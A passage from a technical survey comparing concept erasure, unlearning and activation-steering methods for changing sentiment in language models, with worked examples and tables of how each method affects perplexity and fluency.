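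*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) bases a training method on this distinction. Its KL penalty applies only to changes in the distribution among correct answers, not to how far the model has moved away from wrong ones. Applied to sentiment, the method would penalize a model for changing the mix of cheerful continuations but not for dropping gloomy ones.

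## Erasing a concept from representations or weights

After training with Quark, a model can still recognise gloom, whereas erasure cuts off its access to the concept. If the concept helped the model predict the next word, any method that erases it will make those predictions worse. Any further loss is avoidable damage. A published perplexity includes both losses, so it is hard to judge a method without knowing roughly how large the unavoidable loss is.

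### The loss no method can avoid

Suppose an ideal predictor knows the true probability of every next token *X*. The text so far gives it the concept *Z* and everything else, *T*. Its average loss, the mean of −ln p over the tokens that actually occur, is the entropy H(X | T, Z). If someone hides the concept, the best it can do is H(X | T). The difference is the conditional mutual information between the token and the concept:

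I(X; Z | T) = H(X | T) − H(X | T, Z)

Hiding the concept raises the ideal predictor's average loss by I, which is never negative and is zero only if the concept adds no information about the next token beyond what the rest of the text provides. Since perplexity is *e* to the power of the average loss, this multiplies the predictor's perplexity by e^I.

Suppose half of all film reviews are positive. After "The film was", the next word in a positive review is "great" with probability 0.8 and "awful" with probability 0.2. In a negative review, these probabilities are reversed. A predictor given the sentiment has an average loss of 0.500 and a perplexity of 1.65. Without the sentiment, both words are equally likely, so the loss is 0.693 and the perplexity is 2. The loss rises by 0.193, which is the mutual information between the sentiment and the next word, and perplexity rises by 21 percent.

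Few words depend so strongly on sentiment. If one token in ten did and the others didn't depend on it at all, perplexity over the whole text would rise by only 2 percent. Perplexity also rises less when one sentiment is much more common. If 90 percent of the reviews were positive, the predictor without the sentiment would have a perplexity of 1.77 in the example, because "great" would usually be the right guess.

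This minimum applies when the changed model scores held-out human text, because the writers' word choices depended on sentiment. If a model's perplexity on film reviews rises by less than the minimum, it can probably still use sentiment. Real models are not ideal, though, and removing sentiment raises perplexity less in a model that used it poorly.

The perplexity of generated text has no such minimum, because the changed model chooses the words and a separate model that still has access to sentiment scores them. If the changed model continues positive reviews with "great" and "awful" equally often, the perplexity is 2.5. If the changed model always writes "great", the perplexity is 1.25, below the original 1.65. It could also avoid a verdict and write that the film was two hours long. A small rise in the perplexity of generated text is therefore no evidence that the concept is still there.

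The size of the unavoidable loss also depends on what else the erasure has to remove. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an invented example in which 70 percent of the verbs are "goes" and 30 percent are "walk". Knowing which verb comes next is enough to know whether it is singular or plural, even after grammatical number itself has been erased, so removing every trace of number would also require removing the choice of verb. Similarly, if a model's training data contained only sad texts about funerals, the model could not lose all information about sadness without also losing information about funerals.

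To avoid this problem, Guerner and colleagues measure information as if the part of an activation that encodes the concept varied independently of the rest. By this measure, erasing a linear subspace removed most of the information about verbal number and about some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. For number, erasing a single direction was enough, and most other information survived. This is one of the few results on erasing sentiment, but it concerns information about the next word, not the fluency of whole texts.

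### LEACE and the smallest possible change

*LEACE* (2023) presents a formula for erasing a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible. It aims to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the concept from the activations better than a constant guess would. If 60 percent of the texts are positive, for instance, a classifier should do no better than giving every text a 60 percent chance of being positive.

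The researchers prove that linear classifiers can't predict the concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. A linear classifier's average score for the positive or negative texts depends only on that group's average activation, so if the two averages are equal, both groups get the same average score. The usual loss functions are convex, so varying the score around that average cannot reduce the expected loss. If the averages differ, a linear classifier can use the difference to predict the concept.

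In the earlier example with two-number activations, a positive text was at (3, 4) and a negative one at (−1, 4), and erasure set the first number to zero. Moving both texts to their average, (1, 4), makes them just as hard to separate but reduces the mean squared change from 5 to 4.

In real activations, many of the numbers are correlated. For an activation *x* with the overall average μ, the solution is

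r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from *x* removes the concept.

The rescaling matters when one number tracks two properties. Suppose the first number tracks both sentiment and sentence length, while the second tracks only length, and the first tends to rise by 0.5 for every unit of the second. If a text is at (3, 2) relative to the average, deleting the first number would move it to (0, 2). LEACE moves it to (1, 2), because the length alone predicts a first number of 1. A linear classifier cannot use this remaining 1 to detect sentiment, but later layers can still use it as information about length. An older method, SAL (spectral attribute removal), also prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept,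 but it does not account for such correlations or preserve the overall average.

Neither method guarantees that the concept is completely removed. If positive texts had a value of −1 or 1 on some dimension and negative texts had 0, the two groups could have the same average, yet a nonlinear classifier would easily tell them apart. Language models are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use information that a linear classifier cannot find.

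### Erasing part of speech from every layer

*LEACE* tested the method on language models by erasing part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. It applied the formula to the input of every layer in seven models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. Erasing at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so it computed the erasers in layer order, each from activations that the earlier ones had already changed. As a control, it deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

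The table gives the loss, in bits per byte, on held-out text for four of the models. The last column shows the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Original | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
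| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Perplexity per byte is 2 to the power of these values. For LLaMA 7B, it rose from 1.61 to 3.32 with LEACE and to 9.45 with SAL. If tokens average four bytes, LEACE multiplied perplexity per token by about 18.

Deleting a random subspace did almost no harm, so the loss does not come merely from having fewer dimensions. However, this control is probably too weak, because a random subspace likely contains less of the activations' variation than the part-of-speech subspace does.

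SAL meets the same standard of erasure as the method it was compared with, so its extra loss of 1.51 bits on LLaMA 7B was unnecessary. The researchers note that anyone who had tested only SAL would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

Token frequencies show that LEACE also causes some avoidable damage. An ideal predictor without access to part of speech could still use how common each token is, so unavoidable loss cannot push a model past the value in the last column. SAL exceeded that limit in all seven models, and LEACE exceeded it in three of the four Pythia models. On Pythia 12B, at least 0.54 of the bits lost with LEACE were avoidable. For the LLaMA models, the experiment cannot separate avoidable from unavoidable loss.

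These increases are a poor guide to how much erasing sentiment would harm a model, because part of speech constrains nearly every word in a sentence, whereas sentiment matters for only some. Erasing a narrower concept can do much less harm. When the researchers used LEACE to remove gender from the final layer of BERT, an older model built to read text rather than write it, the accuracy of a classifier predicting people's professions from short biographies fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

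In BERT, LEACE removed part of speech by deleting only 17 dimensions. INLP, an older method, repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it finds. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 dimensions and still not fully removed part of speech. A smaller edit matters because, according to the paper, using INLP on several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. The LEACE experiments measure predictions on existing text, so they leave open how fluently a model writes after a concept is erased.

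### Why gradient ascent damages text

Most research on erasing concepts from weights removes knowledge rather than style, such as memorised passages, facts, personal details and expertise in biological weapons or hacking. It shows how the methods damage text, but the amount of damage may be different for sentiment. Erasing sentiment could do less damage, because a model that no longer writes gloomy text can still write many good sentences, whereas a model asked for an erased email address has no correct answer left to give. It could also do more damage, because sentiment runs through ordinary prose and is harder to isolate than a fact, which comes up in few contexts.

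In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied the simplest method, gradient ascent, to passages memorised by GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3.

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training goal, so its updates get larger as the model approaches that goal, rather than smaller as in ordinary training. If the model gives the unwanted token a probability *p*, each step lowers that token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p* and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the model continues "She lives on" with "Elm" 90 percent of the time. The push against "Elm" starts with a strength of 0.1 and reaches 0.99 once the token's probability has fallen to 1 percent. The process has no natural end because the loss can grow forever.

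Jang and colleagues stopped the removal process once the model could reproduce the passages no better than text it had never seen. The table shows the results of removing 32 passages of 200 tokens each. Perplexity is measured on held-out text from the Pile, the collection on which GPT-Neo was trained.

| GPT-Neo size | Perplexity | Average accuracy on nine tests (%) | Dialogue score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
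| 125 million | 17.83 → 577.56 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.46 → 15.83 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.44 → 17.93 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model kept its accuracy although its perplexity rose by 72 percent. Jang and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent flattens the probabilities without changing which token is most likely. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 might become 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. A test that scores only the most likely token would give the same result, but sampling would produce the least likely of the three two and a half times as often. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't rule out worse writing. The 1.3-billion-parameter model fits this pattern, since its dialogue score fell by a quarter while its accuracy barely changed.

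Flattening cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the text also became repetitive. A model that had unlearned a page from an illustrator's blog kept repeating "I've been working on it for a while now" when given the start of that page. The text was generated by always choosing the most likely token, which encourages loops, but the model had reproduced the page correctly with the same setting before unlearning.

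The damage from gradient ascent also depends on what the model has to forget. The 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points of average accuracy after unlearning eight passages from company emails, mostly lists of addresses, but 4.5 points after unlearning eight passages from patents. Jang and colleagues observe that unlearning highly structured text tends to do less harm than unlearning ordinary English. This makes sense, since penalising an English paragraph also penalises its grammar and common words. Gloomy prose is much closer to the patents than to the address lists, so gradient ascent looks like a poor choice for removing sentiment.

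Unlearning 128 passages at once badly reduced accuracy at every model size, but unlearning the same 128 in four batches of 32 did almost no harm.

### Replacing the answer instead of suppressing it

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare gradient ascent to a seesaw, because pushing down the probability of the right answer pushes up that of other tokens, whether or not they make sense. Their method instead uses ordinary training to teach the model vague but relevant answers to sensitive questions. Another language model rewrites each question in several ways and supplies the answers, which are mixed with general text for training. For example, when asked how fans can contact an invented person, the trained model should say that they can use "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of giving her email address.

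The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with a set of private details, and GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5. All the methods in the table also trained the model to keep its other knowledge, using either ordinary training on the answers it should retain or a KL penalty. NPO is negative preference optimisation, the gentler variant of gradient ascent that Scholten and colleagues used.

| Method | Perplexity, forgotten questions | Fluency, forgotten questions | Fluency, retained questions |
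|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.60 | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary training | 1.33 | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 43.71 | 1.20 | 3.19 |
| NPO, ordinary training | 1.46 | 1.12 | 3.76 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 27.08 | 4.65 | 4.75 |
| ReLearn | 13.23 | 4.94 | 4.99 |

Gradient ascent makes the model repeat tokens such as "at", which gives its text the lowest perplexity but the worst fluency. The repetition resembles the carrot loops reported by Macocco and colleagues. ReLearn raised perplexity by more than 50%, yet GPT-4o rated its answers as fluent as before.

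Gradient ascent also ruined answers to questions that the model was supposed to keep answering. ReLearn avoided this, but it made the model forget only 88 percent of the target answers, compared with 100 percent for gradient ascent. Under the strict definition in *Position*, the model forgot nothing, because ReLearn only hid the old answers behind new ones. That objection hardly matters to a developer who wants less gloomy writing. ReLearn's approach should transfer well to sentiment, since neutral rewrites of gloomy text are easy to produce, though the experiments did not test this.

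### Editing selected weights

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict how the weights can change. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called LaW, which edits weight matrices that earlier research had linked to storing facts. Each matrix turns one list of numbers, called a key, into another, called a value. For the fact that OpenAI developed ChatGPT, the key is the activation at the last word of "ChatGPT is developed by".

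LaW looks for a change Δ to the matrix that disturbs the outputs for the unwanted keys *K_w* as much as possible, but hardly disturbs the outputs for ordinary keys *K*:

maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

If ordinary text almost always produced keys like (5, 0) and the fact had the key (1, 3), a change that responded only to the second number would scramble the fact and leave everything else alone. The researchers estimate the ordinary keys from 100,000 Wikipedia texts. They start Δ from the edit made by an existing method, MEMIT, which they use to make the model end the text where the fact should come.

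They compared LaW with SeUL, which applies gradient ascent only to the sensitive parts of each sentence. The table gives the log perplexity of GPT-2 XL on 1,000 samples of web text after removing three sets of facts. The numbers in the header are counts of the facts the model originally answered correctly.

| Method | zsRE (1,212 facts) | CounterFactual (3,680) | Wiki-Latest (26,896) |
|---|---|---|---|
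| Original model | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| SeUL | 2.69 | 10.82 | 96.95 |
| MEMIT | 2.67 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| LaW | 2.68 | 2.73 | 2.75 |

On the largest set, LaW increased log perplexity by 0.09. If these are natural logarithms, ordinary perplexity rose 9 percent, from 14.3 to 15.6. SeUL did no noticeable harm on the smallest set but destroyed the model on the largest.

SeUL's score of 10.82 on the middle set matches the natural logarithm of 50,257, the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The model was therefore predicting web text about as well as if it had given every token the same probability, which is the flattest possible distribution. On the largest set, it did far worse than random guessing. Its log perplexity of 96.95 means that it was very confident in the wrong tokens.

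LaW's advantage comes partly from removing less. On the largest set, the model could still answer 19 percent of the facts after LaW and 30 percent after MEMIT, but none after SeUL. More thorough removal does more damage to the model's other abilities. When Wang, Wu and colleagues raised β from 0.2 to 0.5 on CounterFactual, the share of surviving facts fell from 13 to 2 percent, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests also fell, from 48 to 39 percent.

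The same method probably would not work as well for sentiment. Unlike a fact, gloom has no subject and no particular place in the sentence where the answer comes, and the keys of gloomy sentences probably overlap a great deal with those of ordinary ones. If so, any change large enough to remove gloom could quickly reach the limit β.

### Training for fluency on the erased topic

Keeping ordinary text intact does not ensure that a model writes well when someone asks about the erased topic. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore train for it directly. Their method, ELM, uses the same kind of ratio as DExperts, but replaces the expert and anti-expert models with two prompts. One introduces the text as the work of a novice in, say, biological weapons, and the other as the work of a specialist:

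P_erased(token) ∝ P(token) × (P(token | novice) / P(token | specialist))^η

The model learns to reproduce these modified probabilities on texts about the unwanted topic, and its original probabilities on other texts. A third term, the fluency loss, trains the model on continuations generated from the modified probabilities, so that it learns to write whole passages after a prompt on the erased topic.

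Gandikota and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on questions about biological weapons and hacking, and used Llama 3.1 8B to measure the perplexity of the generated text. The original model's text had a perplexity of 6.0. After ELM without its fluency loss term, perplexity was 29.8 and the model wrote gibberish. With the term, perplexity was 11.0. In both cases, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64 percent to within two points of 30 percent, where random guessing would give 25 percent.

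The larger models did not need the extra term, the fluency loss. For Llama 3 70B, perplexity rose from 2.8 to 4.8 with the fluency loss and to 4.3 without it. For Qwen2.5 32B, it rose from 3.2 to 4.8 with the loss and to 5.1 without it. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at classifying which text belongs to the topic, so the first term alone gives them sensible probabilities to train towards.

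Perplexity is a weak basis for comparing fluency, as the ELM experiments show. When random targets replaced those of both the erasing and fluency terms, perplexity was 9.5, slightly better than with the full method, but the published example from that version is a nonsense word repeated with rising numbers. On Llama 3 8B, ELM cut perplexity from 9.1 to 4.5, which could mean clearer writing or more repetition.

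### Suppressing sparse features

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge fluency instead, and ELM did much worse. Their method, *CRISP*, tries to limit the damage by choosing more precisely what to suppress. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a long list of features, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Single features often correspond to a recognisable topic.

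CRISP selects features that are active more often and more strongly on unwanted texts, such as virology abstracts, than on harmless texts from the same field, such as general biology abstracts. It then trains the model to suppress these features on the unwanted texts while keeping its activations on the harmless texts unchanged. Another loss term keeps the final-layer activations close to the original model's on 20 ordinary sentences about the field.

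Claude Sonnet 4 rated the fluency of responses from 0 to 2 on prompts about the erased subject and on related harmless prompts. The table also includes RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the model to replace its activations on unwanted texts with a random vector.

| Model and subject | Original | ELM | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
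| Gemma 2 2B, biology | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cybersecurity | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, cybersecurity | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

CRISP was the most fluent of the three methods in every row, but it still lost between 10 and 38 percent of the original score. On Llama, it also had the lowest accuracy of the three on the hazardous questions for both subjects, so its fluency there did not come from removing less. ELM's very low fluency scores on biology are hard to reconcile with the moderate perplexities Gandikota and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Ashuach and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods, so the size of ELM's disadvantage is uncertain.

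The comparison with harmless text from the same field is the part most relevant to sentiment. Contrasting gloomy film reviews with cheerful ones, like the two sets used for DExperts, should leave features for cinema unchanged. Experiments on hazardous knowledge cannot show whether sentiment has features that are separate enough from the rest of the writing.

### Unlearning with a sentiment direction

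In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present two unlearning methods that, like RMU, change a model's activations on texts about hazardous biology and hacking. They replace RMU's random vector with a direction that represents a concept, such as sentiment. The sentiment direction comes from the weights of a linear classifier trained on film reviews. One method trains the model to add this direction to its activations on the hazardous texts, and the other trains it to remove the part of those activations that lies along the direction. Both train the model to keep its activations on Wikipedia text the same.

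The models also classified film reviews differently after training, although the training texts were unrelated to films. The table shows how Zephyr-7B classified negative reviews, with any answer other than "positive" or "negative" counted as invalid.

| Training | Labelled negative (%) | Labelled positive (%) | Invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.5 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Adding a random vector | 77.1 | 16.8 | 6.1 |
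| Adding the positive direction | 43.9 | 44.9 | 11.2 |
| Removing the sentiment direction | 44.2 | 53.2 | 2.6 |

Removal seems simply to have made the model in the last row worse at telling positive and negative reviews apart. It labelled 53 percent of negative reviews as positive, up from 13 percent, and 67 percent of positive reviews as positive, down from 92 percent. Dang and colleagues instead describe the result as an increase in positive sentiment, and report that removing the opposite direction made the model label more positive reviews as negative. But removing a direction and removing its opposite are mathematically the same operation, and the two Zephyr models have identical scores for general and hazardous knowledge.

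This is what erasure should do, but it is bad for a developer who only wants friendlier writing and still needs the model to recognise complaints. Removal also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.4 to 49.5 percent, whereas adding the positive direction lowered it only to 54.8 percent.

The share of invalid answers is a rough sign of broken output, and it varies widely. When Mistral-7B classified positive reviews, 93 percent of its answers were invalid after training with a random vector, but only 1 percent were after training with the direction for negative sentiment. On negative reviews, another Mistral model trained with a random vector gave almost no invalid answers. A model that gives valid answers may still be unable to write a fluent paragraph, and the sentiment experiments did not include longer text.

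### Damage to neighbouring text

Many studies check for side effects on general text such as Wikipedia, which can miss damage on text closer to the removed concept. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, divide the changed model's perplexity by the original model's on three kinds of text: what the model should forget, harmless text from the same field, and unrelated text. A ratio of 1 means perplexity did not change.

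For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the ratios were about 10,000 on hazardous text, 100 on harmless text from the same fields and 1.0 on Wikipedia. A developer who checked only Wikipedia would conclude that RMU had no side effects. Erasure probably doesn't require most of the increase on hazardous text, because someone who knows nothing about virology can still predict much of the grammar in a virology article.

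TRIAGE measures how sensitive the loss on each kind of text is to small changes in the weights, and how much unlearning changes that sensitivity. It then sorts methods into four classes: no real change, change mostly around the target, at least as much change in neighbouring text, and change everywhere. RMU was classed as changing the model mostly around the target, with shifts of 7.05 percent on hazardous text, 6.04 percent on neighbouring text and 0.24 percent on Wikipedia. But perplexity on neighbouring text rose a hundredfold, so this label understates the damage there. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the same method can fall into different classes on different models and benchmarks, so a good result on one model may not hold for another.

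To test whether negative sentiment has been erased, one could measure perplexity on negative film reviews, neutral descriptions of the same films and articles on unrelated subjects. If erasure works, perplexity on the negative reviews has to rise by roughly the amount that sentiment information used to reduce it. A large rise on the neutral descriptions would be avoidable damage.

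## Steering with vectors added to activations

Erasing sentiment from a model removes its ability to recognise a complaint. In principle, adding a steering vector avoids this, because it shifts the activations for cheerful and gloomy texts by the same amount, which preserves the difference between them. A developer can also change the vector's strength from one request to the next, and how much the text degrades depends mainly on that strength.

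### From contrasting texts to a steering vector

The most common way to build a steering vector is to take a difference of means. The developer collects pairs of texts that differ in the attribute and as little as possible in anything else, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. With *N* pairs, where x⁺ shows the attribute and x⁻ shows its opposite or its absence, the vector is

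s = (1/N) × Σ [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)]

While the model generates, the program adds the vector to the activation *h* at that layer, multiplied by the steering strength λ:

h′ = h + λs

The method that Macocco and colleagues tested under the name CAA works this way.

Suppose the layer outputs only two numbers. "The soup was delicious" produces (5, 3) and "The soup was disgusting" produces (1, 2). A second pair, about a thrilling and a tedious football match, produces (4, 7) and (2, 6). The differences are (4, 1) and (2, 1), so the vector is their average, (3, 1). The second number mostly separates food from sport, and that difference cancels out because each subject appears in both a positive and a negative sentence. But the positive sentence in each pair also happens to score 1 higher on the second number, so the vector includes this chance difference as well as the sentiment.

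The average positive text is at (4.5, 5) and the average negative one is at (1.5, 4), so λ = 1 moves a text at the negative average to the positive average. It moves a neutral text halfway between them, at (3, 4.5), to (6, 5.5), where the first number is already higher than in any of the examples. With λ = 5, the same neutral text moves to (18, 9.5), far from anything the model produced for the four sentences.

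A negative λ subtracts the vector. Here that makes text gloomier, so removing gloom requires a positive λ. If a vector points from harmless towards toxic text, removing toxicity requires a negative λ. In both cases, steering changes the activations by the same amount even when the attribute is absent, so subtracting a toxicity vector affects the activations for a polite sentence as much as those for an insulting one.

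The contrasting texts used to build a vector also determine how it changes the model's writing. A vector built from cheerful and gloomy texts makes gloomy writing cheerful, while one built from neutral and gloomy texts makes it more neutral. The same λ can represent different steering strengths in different papers, because some researchers rescale their vectors to a length of 1 and others keep the original length.

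### Steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured how longer text changes as λ grows. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten. The researchers steered sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, building the vectors for the first three from 100 pairs of texts each. They tried eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 documents per setting.

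To assess text quality, they measured perplexity and Distinct-2, here the number of different bigrams divided by the total number of bigrams. Each news article came with human-written summaries, so they could also compare the model's summary with one of these using ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares meaning using embeddings.

The table shows how far steering and prompting moved the sentiment of news summaries written by the smallest Llama model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each score is the average of the scores from a word-list method and a trained classifier.

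| Intervention | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| λ = −2 | −0.55 |
| λ = −1 | −0.30 |
| Prompt asking for a negative emphasis | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 |
| Prompt asking for a positive emphasis | 0.27 |
| λ = 1 | 0.20 |
| λ = 2 | 0.79 |

At λ = 1, steering towards positive text scored slightly lower than prompting for it. Steering did clearly better only at λ = 2. Some of the rise to 0.79 may come from repeated positive words, which raise a word-list score even when the sentence around them is incoherent.

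Sentiment steering did little harm at low strengths. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ROUGE and BERTScore stayed stable at steering strengths (λ) between −1.5 and 1.5, then fell steadily. Perplexity and Distinct-2 worsened mildly, and only at larger strengths. Steering towards toxicity did much more damage, starting just above λ = 1. Across all the models, Braun and colleagues found that every kind of measure worsened substantially beyond |λ| = 2.

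GPT-5 mini rated summaries from 0 to 1 for fluency and for faithfulness to the source, as a check on the automatic measures. These ratings apparently come from steering for readability, where a positive λ makes the language simpler.

| λ | Fluency | Distinct-2 | Faithfulness | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
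| −1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Fluency hardly changed up to a strength of 1 in either direction, but it fell by more than a quarter at 1.5 and by more than half at 2. A limit of 2 is therefore too high for this attribute, and a developer who wants to keep the original fluency would have to stop at about 1.

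Distinct-2 followed the fluency ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.96 over the eleven strengths. This agrees with the high correlation that Macocco and colleagues found for the type-token ratio, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that get worse with distance from zero will correlate. The exception at λ = 0.5 is more informative, because distinct-2 fell from 0.93 to 0.88, meaning the share of repeated bigrams rose from 7 to 12 percent, but fluency did not fall. Simple language uses fewer different words, so some repetition is normal.

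Larger models stayed coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones. Braun and colleagues suggest that the additional layers can compensate for the added vector. They also found that larger models responded more strongly to steering, whereas Macocco and colleagues found them harder to steer. The choice of attributes may explain the difference, since nearly any summary can be made more positive but few texts can naturally mention carrots.

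### Invented facts before repetition

The summaries deteriorated as the steering strength λ grew. They first included made-up facts that suited the steering direction, and started repeating words associated with it only at higher strengths.

The researchers measured the first stage by counting contradictions with the source in 25 news summaries per setting. For sentiment steering on the smallest Llama model, the count rose from 4 without steering to 10 at λ = −1.5 and 9 at λ = 1.5. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 1 to 3 and 4. Readability steering did less harm, with 7 and 5 contradictions on the small model. The samples are too small for precise rates, particularly on the larger model, but all four sentiment-steering counts are at least double the same model's count without steering.

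One article reported that people had criticised the airline Finnair for how it described its flights over Ukraine after the MH17 disaster. The unsteered summary included the criticism. With λ = 1.5, the small model wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers" and replaced Malaysia Airlines with Singapore Airlines. The steered sentence is fluent, and perplexity and Distinct-2 cannot detect that it reverses the story. ROUGE and BERTScore may not detect it either, since much of the vocabulary stays the same. On the larger model, both stayed stable over the range of strengths in which the contradictions increased.

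This kind of damage matters most when the source is gloomy. Steering can make a summary of bad news simpler and keep it true, but can't make it cheerful without leaving something out or making something up. The same steering could be harmless in a story or an advertisement, where there may be no facts to contradict.

### Removing toxicity that was not there

Braun and colleagues could not test whether steering removes toxicity, because the unsteered summaries contained almost none. Toxicity scores stayed close to zero at negative steering strengths. Testing removal requires prompts that bring out the attribute. Macocco and colleagues used such prompts and found that steering reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did.

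The summaries show that a push away from toxicity can damage harmless text. When the smallest Llama model summarised an article about household spending on energy under a negative λ, it produced a barely grammatical string of phrases that kept repeating words such as "positive", "supportive" and "generous". The article contained no toxicity to remove, so the vector pushed the text towards exaggerated kindness. In another experiment, on Qwen 3 32B, steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, which suggests that the toxicity vector partly represents sentiment.

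### Prompting and conditional steering

Prompting for a different tone had a negligible effect on text quality. It gave less control than strong steering in small models, but about the same control in large ones. Prompting is therefore the best first choice for a developer who only wants a friendlier tone from a large model.

Combining prompting with steering allows a lower steering strength, λ. With Gemma 3 12B, a sentiment prompt together with λ = ±0.5 moved average sentiment to about ±0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar change. At equal λ, the combination generally damaged text more than steering alone, but it avoids the need for the high strengths at which most of the damage occurs. The advantage over steering alone shrank as λ grew.

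Conditional steering instead leaves out the vector wherever the text already has the wanted attribute. At each token, the program measures how far the current activation lies along the line from the average negative example to the average positive one, with 0 at the negative end and 1 at the positive end:

t = (h − μ⁻) · s / (s · s)

Here μ⁻ is the average negative activation. In the example with the soup and the football match, the program pushes the neutral text at (3, 4.5), which has t = 0.5. A text at (6, 6) has t = 1.55, so it is more positive than the average positive example, and the program does not push it.

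On Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage but may also have weakened control. Relative to unconditional steering at λ = 1, measured degradation for sentiment fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on the three document collections. The effect on sentiment fell by 0.12 on news articles and 0.09 on scientific papers, and did not change on conversations. The loss of control is uncertain because the reported spread of these effects is larger than the effects themselves.

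The experiment also used a steering strength that did little damage, so conditional steering had little to prevent. It might help more at λ = 2, or when removing an attribute that occurs in only a few sentences, because most of the text would then pass through unchanged.

### Suppressing and amplifying a trait

Even if steering towards toxicity ruins text at λ = 2, steering away from it might not. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions for six traits: malice, flattery, a tendency to make things up, humour, passion and helplessness. They built each vector from a model's answers under two kinds of system prompt, one meant to elicit the trait and one meant to suppress it. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherency, which covers whether the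 answer is clear and free of confusion and invented facts.

Coherency fell in both directions, but earlier and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait. Suppressing a trait reduced coherency only when they steered more strongly than necessary. The pattern held for all six traits in both models. Izawa and colleagues attribute it to how unusual the resulting behaviour is, since a model trained as an assistant normally writes neutral answers and has produced very little malicious or helpless text.

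The comparison is partly circular for only one of the six traits, the tendency to make things up, because the coherency measure penalises invented facts.

The readability ratings from Braun and colleagues show no such asymmetry. Fluency was 0.72 at λ = −1.5 and 0.69 at λ = 1.5, and at a strength of 2 the negative direction was worse. Neither end of a readability vector is the model's normal style, so steering in either direction moves the text away from that style. Suppression is probably safer only when the contrasting texts represent how the model usually writes. If so, a vector from gloomy towards neutral text should do less damage than one from gloomy towards cheerful text, though neither study tested this for sentiment.

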